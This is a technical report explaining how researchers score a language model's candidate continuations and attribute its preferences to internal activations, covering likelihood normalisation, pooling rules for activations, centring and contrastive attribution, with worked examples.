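# Attributing a language model's choice among candidate continuations using internal activations

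## What is a candidate continuation, and how does a model score one?

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece. Most texts could continue in several ways, and the model gives some continuations more probability than others. To find out why, researchers can examine the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes to produce its output. They usually run the model on each possible continuation, record the activations, reduce them to one summary per continuation and compare the summaries. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour.

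The text that all the continuations share is the prefix, and each possible continuation is a candidate. Take the prefix "Because of the snow she ordered a cup of", with the candidates "coffee", "tea" and "hot chocolate". (The probabilities in this example are fictitious, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

### From text to probabilities

A model works on tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, and a rarer one takes several. For example, *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a teaching tool for looking inside models, mentions that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Here we treat each word, together with the space in front of it, as one token. The prefix then has nine tokens, "coffee" and "tea" have one each, and "hot chocolate" has two.

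The model replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer consists of an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and both add their output to the running vector at each position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, a way of describing the architecture that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. An activation, from here on, is the vector at one token position and one layer. After layer $\ell$ it is a plain sum:

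$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector for the token, and the other terms are everything that the attention blocks and MLPs have added so far. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. Barez and colleagues treat it, for a fixed input, as roughly a common factor on all the contributions.)

An MLP uses only the vector at its own position, so information moves between positions through attention. At each position, an attention head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors at that position and earlier ones. The architecture prevents it from using later positions, whatever the input. Better matches get larger weights, and the weights sum to one. The head adds up the value vectors of those positions in proportion to the weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and writes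 it into the residual stream.

After the last layer the model multiplies the residual-stream vector by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score per vocabulary token. That score is the token's logit, $z$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, with a sum over the whole vocabulary $V$ in the denominator:

$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{w \in V}\exp(z_w)}$$

The model produces such a prediction at every position, and the one at the last position gives the probabilities for the next token. Suppose the logits of " coffee", " tea" and " hot" at the final "of" are 14.000, 13.307 and 13.125. The softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.24, 0.12 and 0.10. The other 0.54 is spread over the rest of the vocabulary, including " water", " soup" and " the".

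### The same prefix gives the same activations

To score the candidates, a researcher can run the model three times, each time on the prefix plus one candidate. The three runs give the same activations at the nine prefix positions in every layer. *RadixMLP* (Feil and Lipp, 2026) argues this layer by layer. The starting vectors match because the tokens match. Attention at a prefix position uses only that position and earlier ones, so its outputs match too. The MLP then receives equal vectors and gives equal results, so the next layer also starts from matching vectors. *JevSpawn* (2026) extends the argument to the recurrent layers in some newer models, which carry a running state from left to right. Serving software uses this to compute the prefix once for all candidates.

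The argument assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Feil and Lipp found that swapping one implementation of attention for another changed the logits in their tests by up to 0.00022. A change that small is harmless unless two candidates nearly tie. *JET* (Ding, 2026) describes a program that answers multiple-choice questions by scoring the answers. When Ding ran one model on 14,042 questions with two graphics backends, the top choice differed on 328 of them, although the number of correct answers only went from 11,601 to 11,595. A bigger mismatch between candidates probably means a bug. An early version of the same program changed 9 of 20 test answers on a model with recurrent layers. Once Ding restored a clean prefix state before each candidate, all the top choices agreed and no probability was off by more than about 0.0000001.

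The runs must also have the same prefix tokens, not just the same prefix text. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it. If the prefix ends with a space, the tokenizer may make that space a separate token when it processes the prefix alone, but merge it into " coffee" when it processes the whole string. The prefix tokens then differ between the two. Ding's program keeps the boundary between context and answer fixed.

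The last shared position, here the final "of", is the branching position. As *Language-Switching Triggers* points out, the last input position is the only one with access to the entire text. There is one final vector $x$ at that position, the same for all candidates, and the unembedding matrix has one column $u_v$ for each token $v$. So $z_{\text{coffee}} = x \cdot u_{\text{coffee}}$ and $z_{\text{tea}} = x \cdot u_{\text{tea}}$. The first difference that the model makes between the candidates lies in these products and the probabilities that follow from them: one vector, measured along several directions. (With only "hot chocolate" and "hot milk" in the running, the shared text would extend over " hot", and the branching position would be there.)

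The model computes activations specific to a candidate only after that candidate is in the input. For example, the vector at " hot" exists only once a researcher has supplied " hot" or a sampling program has drawn it. This report later considers whether such activations can explain a preference.

### Three meanings of "choice"

Researchers use the word "choice" for three procedures, and one model can come out with a different answer under each.

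In sampling, a program generates text by repeatedly running the model, picking one token from the probabilities at the last position, and appending it. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token each time, so after the snow prefix it always produces " coffee". Random sampling picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The probability of " hot" is 0.10, so if " chocolate" has a probability of 0.90 after " hot", random sampling produces "hot chocolate" about 9 times in 100, since 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09.

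To rank candidates, a researcher supplies them, computes the model's score for each and takes the highest, so the model doesn't have to generate any text. *In Case You Missed It* (2024), a paper on the science-question benchmark ARC, treats this as a form of constrained decoding, since the model cannot answer outside the list. The highest-scoring candidate may be one that the model would rarely generate. Coffee, tea and hot chocolate, for example, have a combined probability of 0.45, so more than half of all sampled continuations would begin with something else. Ranking also requires access to the model's probabilities, so *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics questions, ranks answers for open models but has to use generated text for closed ones.

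Labelling puts the candidates in the prompt, each with a letter, and the model has to choose a letter. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, call this the multiple-choice formulation. They contrast it with the cloze formulation, where the model scores full answer texts without the alternatives in its input, and with a hybrid that lists the options but still scores the full texts. In the multiple-choice formulation, all the candidate texts are in the prefix, so the activations at their positions are the same whichever letter follows, and only the letters differ from run to run. An explanation of how a model picks "B" may not apply to how it scores "tea" as a continuation.

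The format can matter a lot. Qian and colleagues evaluated six Norwegian models in a cloze setup and a multiple-choice setup, and the two rankings of the models were largely reversed (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, was −0.6). The setups also differed in normalisation, metric and aggregation, so the reversal can't be attributed to the format alone. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) made a cleaner comparison in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* by varying whether the prompt listed the options. Across six models of that period, listing the options put much more probability on them, but accuracy fell substantially for two of the models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie.

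### The score of a whole candidate

By the chain rule, the probability of a candidate $y$ after a prefix $x$ is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the prefix and on the candidate's earlier tokens. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Researchers compute the terms by teacher forcing. They feed in the prefix and the candidate together and record the probability the model assigns to each candidate token given the tokens before it. The natural log probability is −1.43 for "coffee" and −2.12 for "tea". "Hot chocolate" has two tokens, with −2.30 for " hot" and −0.11 for " chocolate", so its total is −2.41.

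Each token's term in the score comes from the output at the position before it. Because "coffee" is a single token, its entire score comes from the output at the branching position, and Ding's program skips any further computation for one-token candidates. More generally, the activation at a candidate's last token does not affect that candidate's own likelihood.

The sum also measures the probability that the text *begins* with the candidate, whatever comes afterwards. The 0.12 for "tea" includes the probability of "tea with lemon". If "hot" were also on the list, "hot chocolate" could never score higher than it, because every text that begins with "hot chocolate" also begins with "hot".

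Between two single-token candidates the comparison becomes very simple. The logarithm of the softmax is $\log P(v) = z_v - \log Z$, where $Z$ is the denominator. Both candidates have the same $Z$, so it cancels:

$$\log P(\text{coffee}) - \log P(\text{tea}) = z_{\text{coffee}} - z_{\text{tea}} = 14.000 - 13.307 = 0.693$$

$e^{0.693}$ is 2, the ratio of 0.24 to 0.12. The logit difference is convenient for interpretability work because it determines the ratio of the two probabilities exactly and, layer normalisation aside, is a sum in which each layer's contribution is one term.

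With "hot chocolate" the cancellation fails, because its second token has a denominator of its own:

$$\log P(\text{coffee}) - \log P(\text{hot chocolate}) = (z_{\text{coffee}} - z_{\text{hot}}) + (\log Z_{\text{after hot}} - z_{\text{chocolate}})$$

The first bracket is the logit difference at the branching position, 0.875. The second is the negative log probability of " chocolate" after " hot", 0.105, which depends on every logit at a position that the coffee run doesn't contain. The total is 0.98, so the logit difference alone understates the gap. Adding up raw logits along each candidate wouldn't fix this, because logits from different positions have no common zero. Raising every logit at one position by 5, for example, leaves all the probabilities there unchanged. The logit difference is exact when candidates differ only in their last token. For "hot chocolate" and "hot milk", the "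 hot" term cancels, leaving only the logit difference at " hot".

### Dividing by the set and by the length

Candidate likelihoods don't add up to one, so a researcher who wants a distribution over the list can divide each by their total. In Ding's illustration, likelihoods of 0.06 and 0.02 become 0.75 and 0.25. This preserves their order and three-to-one ratio but leaves out the 0.92 that the model gave to everything else. The 0.75 may look like confidence, but random sampling would produce that answer only 6 times in 100. Adding a third candidate or entering the same one twice changes the figure, and Ding cautions that the division doesn't calibrate it.

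Dividing by length can change the order as well. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so, as *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, explains, the sum goes down as an answer gets longer. Long answers tend to lose for that reason alone. A common remedy is to divide the sum by the number of tokens. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how knowledge passes from training data to outputs, uses the equivalent geometric mean of the token probabilities:

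$$P_{\text{norm}}(y \mid x) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{m} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)^{1/m}$$

For the three drinks, the rules give these scores:

| Score | coffee | tea | hot chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Share of the set | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Geometric mean per token | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Log-probability per character | −0.24 | −0.71 | −0.19 |

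"Hot chocolate" moves from last place to first because its per-token score is the square root of 0.09, or 0.30. Its second token is nearly certain after " hot", which raises the average. Token boundaries alone can have the same effect. If the tokenizer split "coffee" into " cof" and "fee", and "fee" were nearly certain after " cof", the likelihood would stay at 0.24, but the per-token score would rise to 0.49 and "coffee" would rank first again.

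Dividing by characters or bytes avoids this but makes the score depend on spelling. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for model evaluation, objects that such a rule shifts the score of "yes" relative to "no" merely because "no" has fewer letters. If two probabilities in the snow example were swapped, so that "tea" had 0.24 and "coffee" 0.12, the per-character score would still put "coffee" ahead, at −0.35 against −0.48, although it would be half as likely as "tea". *OLMES* also rejects the usual complaint that per-token division depends on the tokenizer, because a ranking holds the model and tokenizer fixed. That seems too quick, since a fixed tokenizer can still split one candidate into two tokens, such as " cof" and "fee", and leave its rival whole.

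No rule wins everywhere. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, compared several on GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the raw likelihood got 73.5% right and the per-token average 67.0%. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the right ending for a passage, the average got 77.2% and the raw likelihood 57.6%. Later work still mixes rules: *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) takes raw log-likelihood for one benchmark, divides by characters for five others and applies a third correction to three more. *In Case You Missed It* calls the decision somewhat arbitrary, and notes that it affects how models rank. (One-letter labels mostly avoid the problem, as they leave hardly any length to correct for.)

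Explaining why a model "preferred" a candidate therefore requires specifying which score was used. The raw likelihood is the probability that the model would produce the candidate under plain random sampling. A length-normalised score is a statistic that researchers calculate from the model's outputs, so explaining why a candidate scores highest partly means explaining the effect of the formula.

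### When one answer has several wordings

The third correction in that list addresses a different problem. A question is usually about meanings, but a model spreads its probability over strings, so strings with the same meaning compete. Holtzman and colleagues called this surface form competition. In their main example, a person wants to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but much of the probability goes to "bathtub", which isn't an option. They also asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America. "USA" scored higher than "Canada", but "U.S. of A." scored lower than "Canada".

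The same thing could be happening in the snow example. If " cocoa" had a probability of 0.16, cocoa and hot chocolate together would have 0.25, more than coffee, even though "hot chocolate" by itself has the lowest likelihood on the list.

To correct for this, they divided a candidate's likelihood by its likelihood after a short neutral text typical of the task, a score they call domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI). If the three drinks have likelihoods of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.018 after "a cup of" alone, the ratios are 0.8, 0.6 and 5, and "hot chocolate" wins because the mention of snow made it five times as likely. The score measures how much the prefix changed a candidate's likelihood, not how likely the candidate is. On OpenBookQA, another science benchmark, it raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 33.2% to 58.0%. On HellaSwag it did worse than the raw likelihood.

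Wiegreffe and colleagues replied that better accuracy doesn't show that competition between wordings had caused the errors, and they worked out when it could matter. Synonyms can hold at most the probability that falls outside the listed options. If that remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two options, regrouping synonyms can't change the winner. With 0.55 on "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 on "puddle", the remainder is 0.10, so "puddle" could reach at most 0.45. (For the three drinks, the remainder is 0.55 and the gap is 0.12, so the bound doesn't rule out a change of winner.) When the prompt listed the options and included two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of instruction-tuned models' predictions. They also noticed that PMI introduces a competition of its own, because it lowers the score of an answer that fits many questions and therefore has a high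 baseline likelihood.

A low likelihood is thus weak evidence that the model "rejected" what a candidate means. The wording may simply be rare.

### Tools for looking inside

All these scores come from the model's output. To connect them with activations, researchers mostly rely on a few tools.

A probe is a small classifier or regression model, usually linear, trained to predict some property, such as whether an answer is correct, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that this information can be decoded from the activations, but does not show that the model uses it.

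Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, to express each of the model's internal vectors as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Each direction, called a sparse feature, is active on few inputs, and people can often name it.

Attribution estimates how much an internal quantity raised or lowered the probability of a given output. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) applies a simple version, which splits the final residual-stream vector into contributions from each component and calculates how much each adds to a logit.

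Ablation tests an attribution by removing an activation or a feature, or replacing it with an average value, and measuring how the output changes.

Prefix activations are identical across candidates, so a probe that takes only the vector at the final "of" returns the same value for "coffee" and "tea". Attribution can distinguish the two at that position because it uses a separate logit for each, both computed from that vector.

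## How are activations recorded and pooled for each candidate?

Prefix activations are the same for every candidate, so a researcher who wants separate summaries for "coffee" and "tea" also has to run the model on those words. Most candidates have more than one token, so the researcher needs a rule for reducing several activations to one vector or number, and the choice of rule can determine which candidate ranks highest.

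### One run per candidate

The researcher first runs the model on the prefix, saves the activations there and stores the model's state, which is everything that later tokens need from earlier ones. (In attention layers, that means the keys and values at each prefix position.) Each candidate then starts from a fresh copy of this state. The researcher feeds in its tokens by teacher forcing, saves the activations at their positions and throws the copy away. In pseudocode:

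```
state, prefix_acts, next_logp = run(prefix_tokens)

for c in candidates:
    work = copy(state)                    # same starting point every time
    c.acts, logp = run(c.tokens, work)    # teacher forcing, no sampling
    c.score = next_logp[c.tokens[0]]      # first token: from the prefix run
    for t in 1 .. len(c.tokens) - 1:
        c.score += logp[t-1][c.tokens[t]]
```

The prefix run gives the log probability of a candidate's first token, so scoring a one-token candidate doesn't require a separate run. Recording its activation does, even though the activation at a candidate's last token doesn't affect that candidate's likelihood.

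Activations depend only on the tokens, so the candidate "hot chocolate" gives the same activations, apart from rounding, whether a researcher typed it or the model sampled it. For sampled text, storing the token IDs is safer than storing the string, because the tokenizer may split the string into different tokens from the ones the model sampled.

### Keeping the candidates apart

The line with `copy` keeps one candidate's tokens from affecting the next candidate. In a model that has only attention layers, the state is a list with an entry for each token, so a program can instead delete a candidate's entries after use. If it does neither, the model will process "tea" as if it came after "a cup of coffee". Recurrent layers combine all the tokens into a state of fixed size, so there are no entries to delete, and only a saved copy can restore the state as it was after "of".

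Ding's program, JET, gave different answers on some test items before it started each candidate from a clean state. For hybrid models, which have both attention and recurrent layers, it now processes candidates one at a time, keeping one stored prefix state and one working state regardless of the number of candidates. For attention-only models, it can process candidates in batches.

Ding then measured how much work this saved on 541 questions, 256 of them yes/no and the rest multiple-choice. Running every candidate from scratch took 1,652 passes over a prefix and 378,526 prefix tokens. Reusing the prefix took 541 passes and 128,583 tokens, or 66% fewer tokens. The program ran 2.23 times as fast with a model of 0.8 billion parameters and 2.18 times as fast with one of 2 billion, though part of the speedup came from resetting caches more efficiently. All 541 outputs, including the probabilities,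 exactly matched those from the separate runs. Ding compared only outputs, but activations can be checked the same way, by running a few candidates from scratch and comparing the results.

### Candidates that begin alike

"Hot chocolate" and "hot apple cider" both begin with " hot", and the loop above processes that token twice. *FastJEV* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) removes this duplication for OmniJev, a family of models that answer questions about images by scoring the listed answers. It arranges the candidates in a tree whose root is the end of the prefix. Two tokens share a node only if they are the same token, at the same position, preceded by the same tokens. So " hot" is one node with two branches, but " cream" in "coffee with cream" and in "tea with cream" would be two nodes. At each fork, *FastJEV* saves the state from which the branches continue.

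Candidates that share nodes must still be scored separately, so the program keeps a map from each candidate's tokens to the tree's nodes. Each candidate has its own entry, even if two share a complete path. To score a candidate, the program uses the map to collect the activations and log probabilities along its path, then passes them to the network that produces the scores.

The tree cut the number of candidate tokens by 26% to 63% on five of the six evaluation sets and made no difference on the sixth, but it often ran slower. On questions about robot tasks, where it removed the most tokens, it took 721 milliseconds per image frame, against 294 for processing the candidates side by side. The forks had split the work into 17 to 19 small calls to the model instead of two large ones. The tree was clearly faster when the candidates had a lot in common. With 64 artificial candidates of 128 tokens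 each that shared three quarters of their content, it was 2.7 times as fast. For a handful of short candidates, the plain loop or a batch is probably the better choice.

*FastJEV* also skips some layers on the candidate tokens to save time. Researchers recording activations should run every layer, because a skipped layer has no activations to record and skipping it changes the input to every later layer.

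### What to save

At each position and layer, a researcher can save the residual stream, the output that the attention block or the MLP adds to it, or sparse features. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes a probe that uses only the sparse features whose averages differ most between the two classes. Some researchers save summary statistics instead of vectors. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses the entropy of each attention head's weights, which measures how widely the head spreads its attention.

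The residual stream is a common default, but two comparisons suggest that it isn't always the best choice. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took points in mathematical solutions where several next tokens were plausible, appended each one, and recorded all three kinds of activation at the new token. It then trained probes to predict which candidates more often led to a correct answer. The best probe on MLP outputs reached a pairwise AUC of 58.7%, against 56.8% for attention outputs and 56.6% for the residual stream. Pairwise AUC is the chance that a score puts the better of two candidates first, so guessing gives 50%. The gaps are no larger than the variation between data splits, about 2.5 points, and each figure is the best of many settings, so the order could easily change. The probe on MLP outputs used 4 numbers from the vector, and the other two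 used 32 each.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports a bigger difference for probes that detect harmful requests about chemistry. Probes on MLP and attention outputs beat probes on the residual stream by 7% to 12% on a log-scaled version of the AUROC (the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one). However, that task involves whole requests, not rival continuations of one prefix.

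Researchers also have to choose which layer to record. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested ten depths in three models. Probes for the truth of an answer had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.89 at one eighth of the way up. From three eighths upward, depth changed the AUROC by at most 0.04 for any model and concept. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) trains a probe at every layer and keeps the one that does best on a separate development set. This is reasonable, because picking the layer on the test data inflates the result.

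### Where to save it

The branching position gives one vector for the whole set, so a summary of each candidate has to come from later positions.

The first candidate token is the earliest position where activations can differ between candidates. Its position number is the same for every candidate, which makes the activations easy to compare. But the model has processed only one token of the candidate by then. For example, "hot chocolate" and "hot apple cider" have identical activations at " hot", so they would get identical summaries.

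Sadeghi and Becker take their activations for answers to questions at the last candidate token, when the model has processed the whole candidate. The vector there can hold information about the whole candidate if attention has carried it forward, but it also depends heavily on which token comes last.

Researchers can put off choosing a pooling rule by saving activations at every token position, but this takes more storage. In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, saving one kind of activation at every layer takes 131,072 numbers per token, or about a quarter of a megabyte at two bytes each. A thousand candidates of ten tokens each would take about 2.6 gigabytes. Pooling before saving takes far less space, but researchers then have to rerun the model to try another rule.

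### Five pooling rules and a disagreement

Take two candidates after the snow prefix, "coffee" with one token and "hot apple cider" with three. Suppose a probe has found a direction $w$ that stands for "winter drink". The projection of a token's activation $h_t$ on it is $s_t = w \cdot h_t$. Let " coffee" have a projection of 2.0, and " hot", " apple" and " cider" projections of 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0. (These numbers are made up.)

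| Rule | Formula | coffee | hot apple cider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | $s_m$ | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_t s_t$ | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Sum | $\sum_t s_t$ | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Learned weights | $\sum_t a_t s_t$ | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The mean puts coffee first, and the other four put cider first. The model, the candidates and the activations are the same throughout.

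The last row uses learned weights. As *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method, a trained query vector scores each token, a softmax turns these scores into weights $a_t$ that sum to one, and a linear classifier takes the weighted average. The 2.6 assumes weights of 0.07, 0.11 and 0.82. Other weights could reverse the result. If " hot" and " apple" had equal weights, coffee would win whenever " cider" got less than about 56% of the total. A one-token candidate always has a weight of 1 on its only token, so training can't change that weight.

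*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists a variant that averages over a sliding window and takes the highest average. With a window of two tokens, cider gets 2.0, the average of 1.0 and 3.0. Coffee gets no score because it is shorter than the window.

Researchers can pool the token vectors and then project the result onto a direction, or project each vector first and then pool the projections. The order doesn't affect the mean or the sum, because projection is linear, but it can change the maximum. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines the mean as an average of per-token projections. For the maximum, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions* takes the largest projection, while *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* takes the largest value of each vector entry and then applies the probe. Suppose two tokens have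 the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the direction is (1, 1). Each projection is 1, so the first rule gives 1. The second rule builds the vector (1, 1), which neither token had, and gives 2.

Each pooling rule discards some information. Last-token pooling drops the earlier positions, except for what attention has carried forward. The mean and the sum lose the order of the tokens and hide whether a signal was weak everywhere or strong in one place. The maximum keeps only the largest value, so "hot apple cider" would still get 3.0 if " apple" had a projection of −5. Learned weights can in principle keep the useful positions, but they need labelled examples and vary between training runs. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours* averages three runs for each probe.

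### Length, punctuation and wording

Length affects the sum most directly. If every token had a projection of 0.5 regardless of its meaning, a five-token candidate would score 2.5 and a one-token candidate 0.5. The sum also depends on the scale's zero point, which is often arbitrary. Subtracting 2 from every projection in the example changes coffee's sum to 0 and cider's to −1.5, so the winner changes. The other four rules still give the same winner, because both candidates' results drop by 2.

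The maximum also favours long candidates, since each token is another chance of a high value. If the projections were independent draws from one normal distribution, the maximum for a ten-token candidate would average about 1.5 standard deviations higher than for a one-token candidate. Neighbouring tokens have related activations, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

Averaging doesn't systematically favour short or long candidates, but it makes the scores of long candidates less extreme. Under the same assumption, the mean over ten tokens varies only about a third as much as a single token's value, so short candidates tend to rank both highest and lowest. Averaging also dilutes the effect of any single token. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) averages over continuations of 128 tokens. At that length, raising one token's projection by 10 raises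 the mean by less than 0.1.

Punctuation is mostly a problem for last-token pooling. If one candidate is "coffee" and the other is "hot apple cider.", last-token pooling uses the activation at the full stop for the second. If the projection there is 0.2, the full stop lowers cider's last-token score from 3.0 to 0.2 and its mean from 1.5 to about 1.2, but leaves its maximum unchanged. Ending every candidate with the same full stop makes the last tokens match. The summaries then describe "coffee." rather than "coffee", so the likelihoods should include the full stop too.

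Wording is harder to deal with. In an example from Gekhman and colleagues, a probe scored several answers to the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. It gave "Volvo Buses" 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, although they counted both as correct. A probe's score may partly reflect which words are in the answer. Yang and colleagues test for this by training the same kind of probe on the token's input embedding, the vector the model starts from before it takes any context into account. That probe got a pairwise AUC of 52.2%, so for their candidates, which token it was explained little.

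### How the rules compare in experiments

Sadeghi and Becker offer the comparison closest to the problem of ranking candidates. One of their two tasks was to tell true answers from false ones in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and they pooled only over the answer tokens. The other was to tell positive from negative reviews, where they pooled over the whole text. The table gives the AUROC of last-token pooling and how much each alternative changed it:

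| Task | Model | Last token | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| True answers | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| True answers | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Reviews | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Reviews | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Reviews | Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

The maximum did worse in every comparison, but Sadeghi and Becker applied a direction estimated from last tokens only to all tokens, so it might have done better with a direction fitted to all positions. They estimated a new direction for the mean, and the differences there are small. None of the gains on reviews was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They suggest that averaging does not hurt results on reviews because sentiment runs through the whole text.

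*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts and three models, using passages of mostly 300 to 500 tokens. A window-based rule called "hierarchical" had the highest average AUROC, 0.780, compared with 0.770 for the mean, 0.764 for the last token and 0.748 for the maximum. The first token scored 0.502, which is about chance. That result doesn't carry over to candidates, because the first token in *PoolBench* is a marker that comes before any text, whereas a candidate's first token follows the whole prefix.

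The winning pooling rule beat the last token by only 0.016, though the gap was 0.042 to 0.113 on concepts of moderate difficulty. The method used to find the direction had a much larger effect than the pooling rule, with the best of four methods beating the worst by 0.147. Agarwal also kept matched passages within 25 tokens of each other in length so that no pooling rule could benefit from length differences. Researchers who compare candidates of different lengths, such as "coffee" and "hot apple cider", lack this control unless they add it themselves.

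The best pooling method differs in other studies. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental themes in text, while the maximum worked best for social and governance themes. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads* found the mean best or tied for best when pooling attention entropies over answer tokens. With a Llama model on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, AUROC was 0.87 for the mean, 0.86 for the maximum and 0.85 for the minimum. For words that the tokenizer splits into pieces, *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) found that averaging over the pieces gave more consistent results across models and prompts than using the first or last piece.

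Max pooling does badly in one study and well in another, and whether the last token beats the mean varies by task. The best pooling rule may depend on whether the signal is in one token or spread over many, which would roughly explain these results. It seems sensible to choose the rule on separate data, or at least to report whether the winner changes under another rule.

### Centring on the candidate set

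Even a good summary contains a lot that has nothing to do with the choice. All the candidates follow the same prefix, so their activations share information about its topic, style and difficulty. Centring removes what they have in common by subtracting the average over the $K$ candidates:

$$\tilde{s}_i = s_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_j$$

The last-token scores of 2.0 and 3.0 become −0.5 and +0.5. The same operation works on whole vectors. (Applied to a prefix activation it gives exactly zero.)

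Centring never changes the order within a set, so it matters only when researchers combine several sets. Suppose one question has three correct answers out of four and another has one out of four. A probe that responds only to the question scores every answer to the first as 1 and every answer to the second as 0. Its AUROC over all eight answers is 0.75, although it doesn't distinguish between answers to the same question. After centring, every score is zero and the AUROC falls to 0.5. Sadeghi and Becker calculate their AUROC over answers to many questions at once, so the 0.957 for true answers may partly reflect differences between questions.

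Yang and colleagues subtract the candidate set's average success rate from each candidate's before they train a probe, and they compute pairwise AUC only between candidates that follow the same prefix. For a second measure, which combines candidates from different prefixes, they also centre the probe's scores. When Ma and colleagues test how much a layer affects the scores, they similarly subtract the average change in the logits, because a shift shared by all the candidates doesn't change the probabilities.

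A centred score depends on which candidates are in the set. Adding "tea" to the other two candidates, with a last-token score of 7.0, would raise the average from 2.5 to 4.0 and lower cider's centred score from +0.5 to −1.0, even though cider's activations would not change.

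## Which internal features made one candidate more likely than another?

An explanation of why the model gave " coffee" a higher probability than " tea" has to start from the prefix activations, which the two candidates share. Each of these activations affects the two probabilities by different amounts. Contrastive attribution estimates both effects and subtracts one from the other. Pooled candidate activations can't explain the difference in probability because the model computes them after it has produced those probabilities.

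### Why this word instead of that one?

GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary attribution method usually gives most of the credit to the last word, "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing". But "crying" and "walking" also fit that pattern, so "from" doesn't explain why the model preferred "barking" to them. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) use this example to ask why a model predicted one word, the target, instead of a particular alternative, the foil. Their method credits "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

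The idea of explaining an event by contrasting it with another comes from philosophy. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) had already applied it to text classifiers, by projecting the classifier's internal representation of a text so that only the features separating two labels remained. Yin and Neubig argue that contrast is even more necessary for explaining language models, because a language model picks from tens of thousands of tokens rather than a few labels, and each pick determines part of speech, number, tense and meaning at once. An attribution for the target token alone mixes the evidence for all of these.

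They adapted three existing methods. One of them, gradient × input, becomes

$$S^*(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t) - q(y_f)\big)\cdot x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of input token $i$, and $q(y_t)$ and $q(y_f)$ are the model's outputs for the target and the foil. The gradient $\nabla$ measures how fast their difference changes as the embedding changes. A positive score means that the token favoured the target. Gradient norm uses only the size of the gradient, so it doesn't show which word a token favoured. Erasure sets an embedding to zero and measures the effect directly, which takes an extra run per token.

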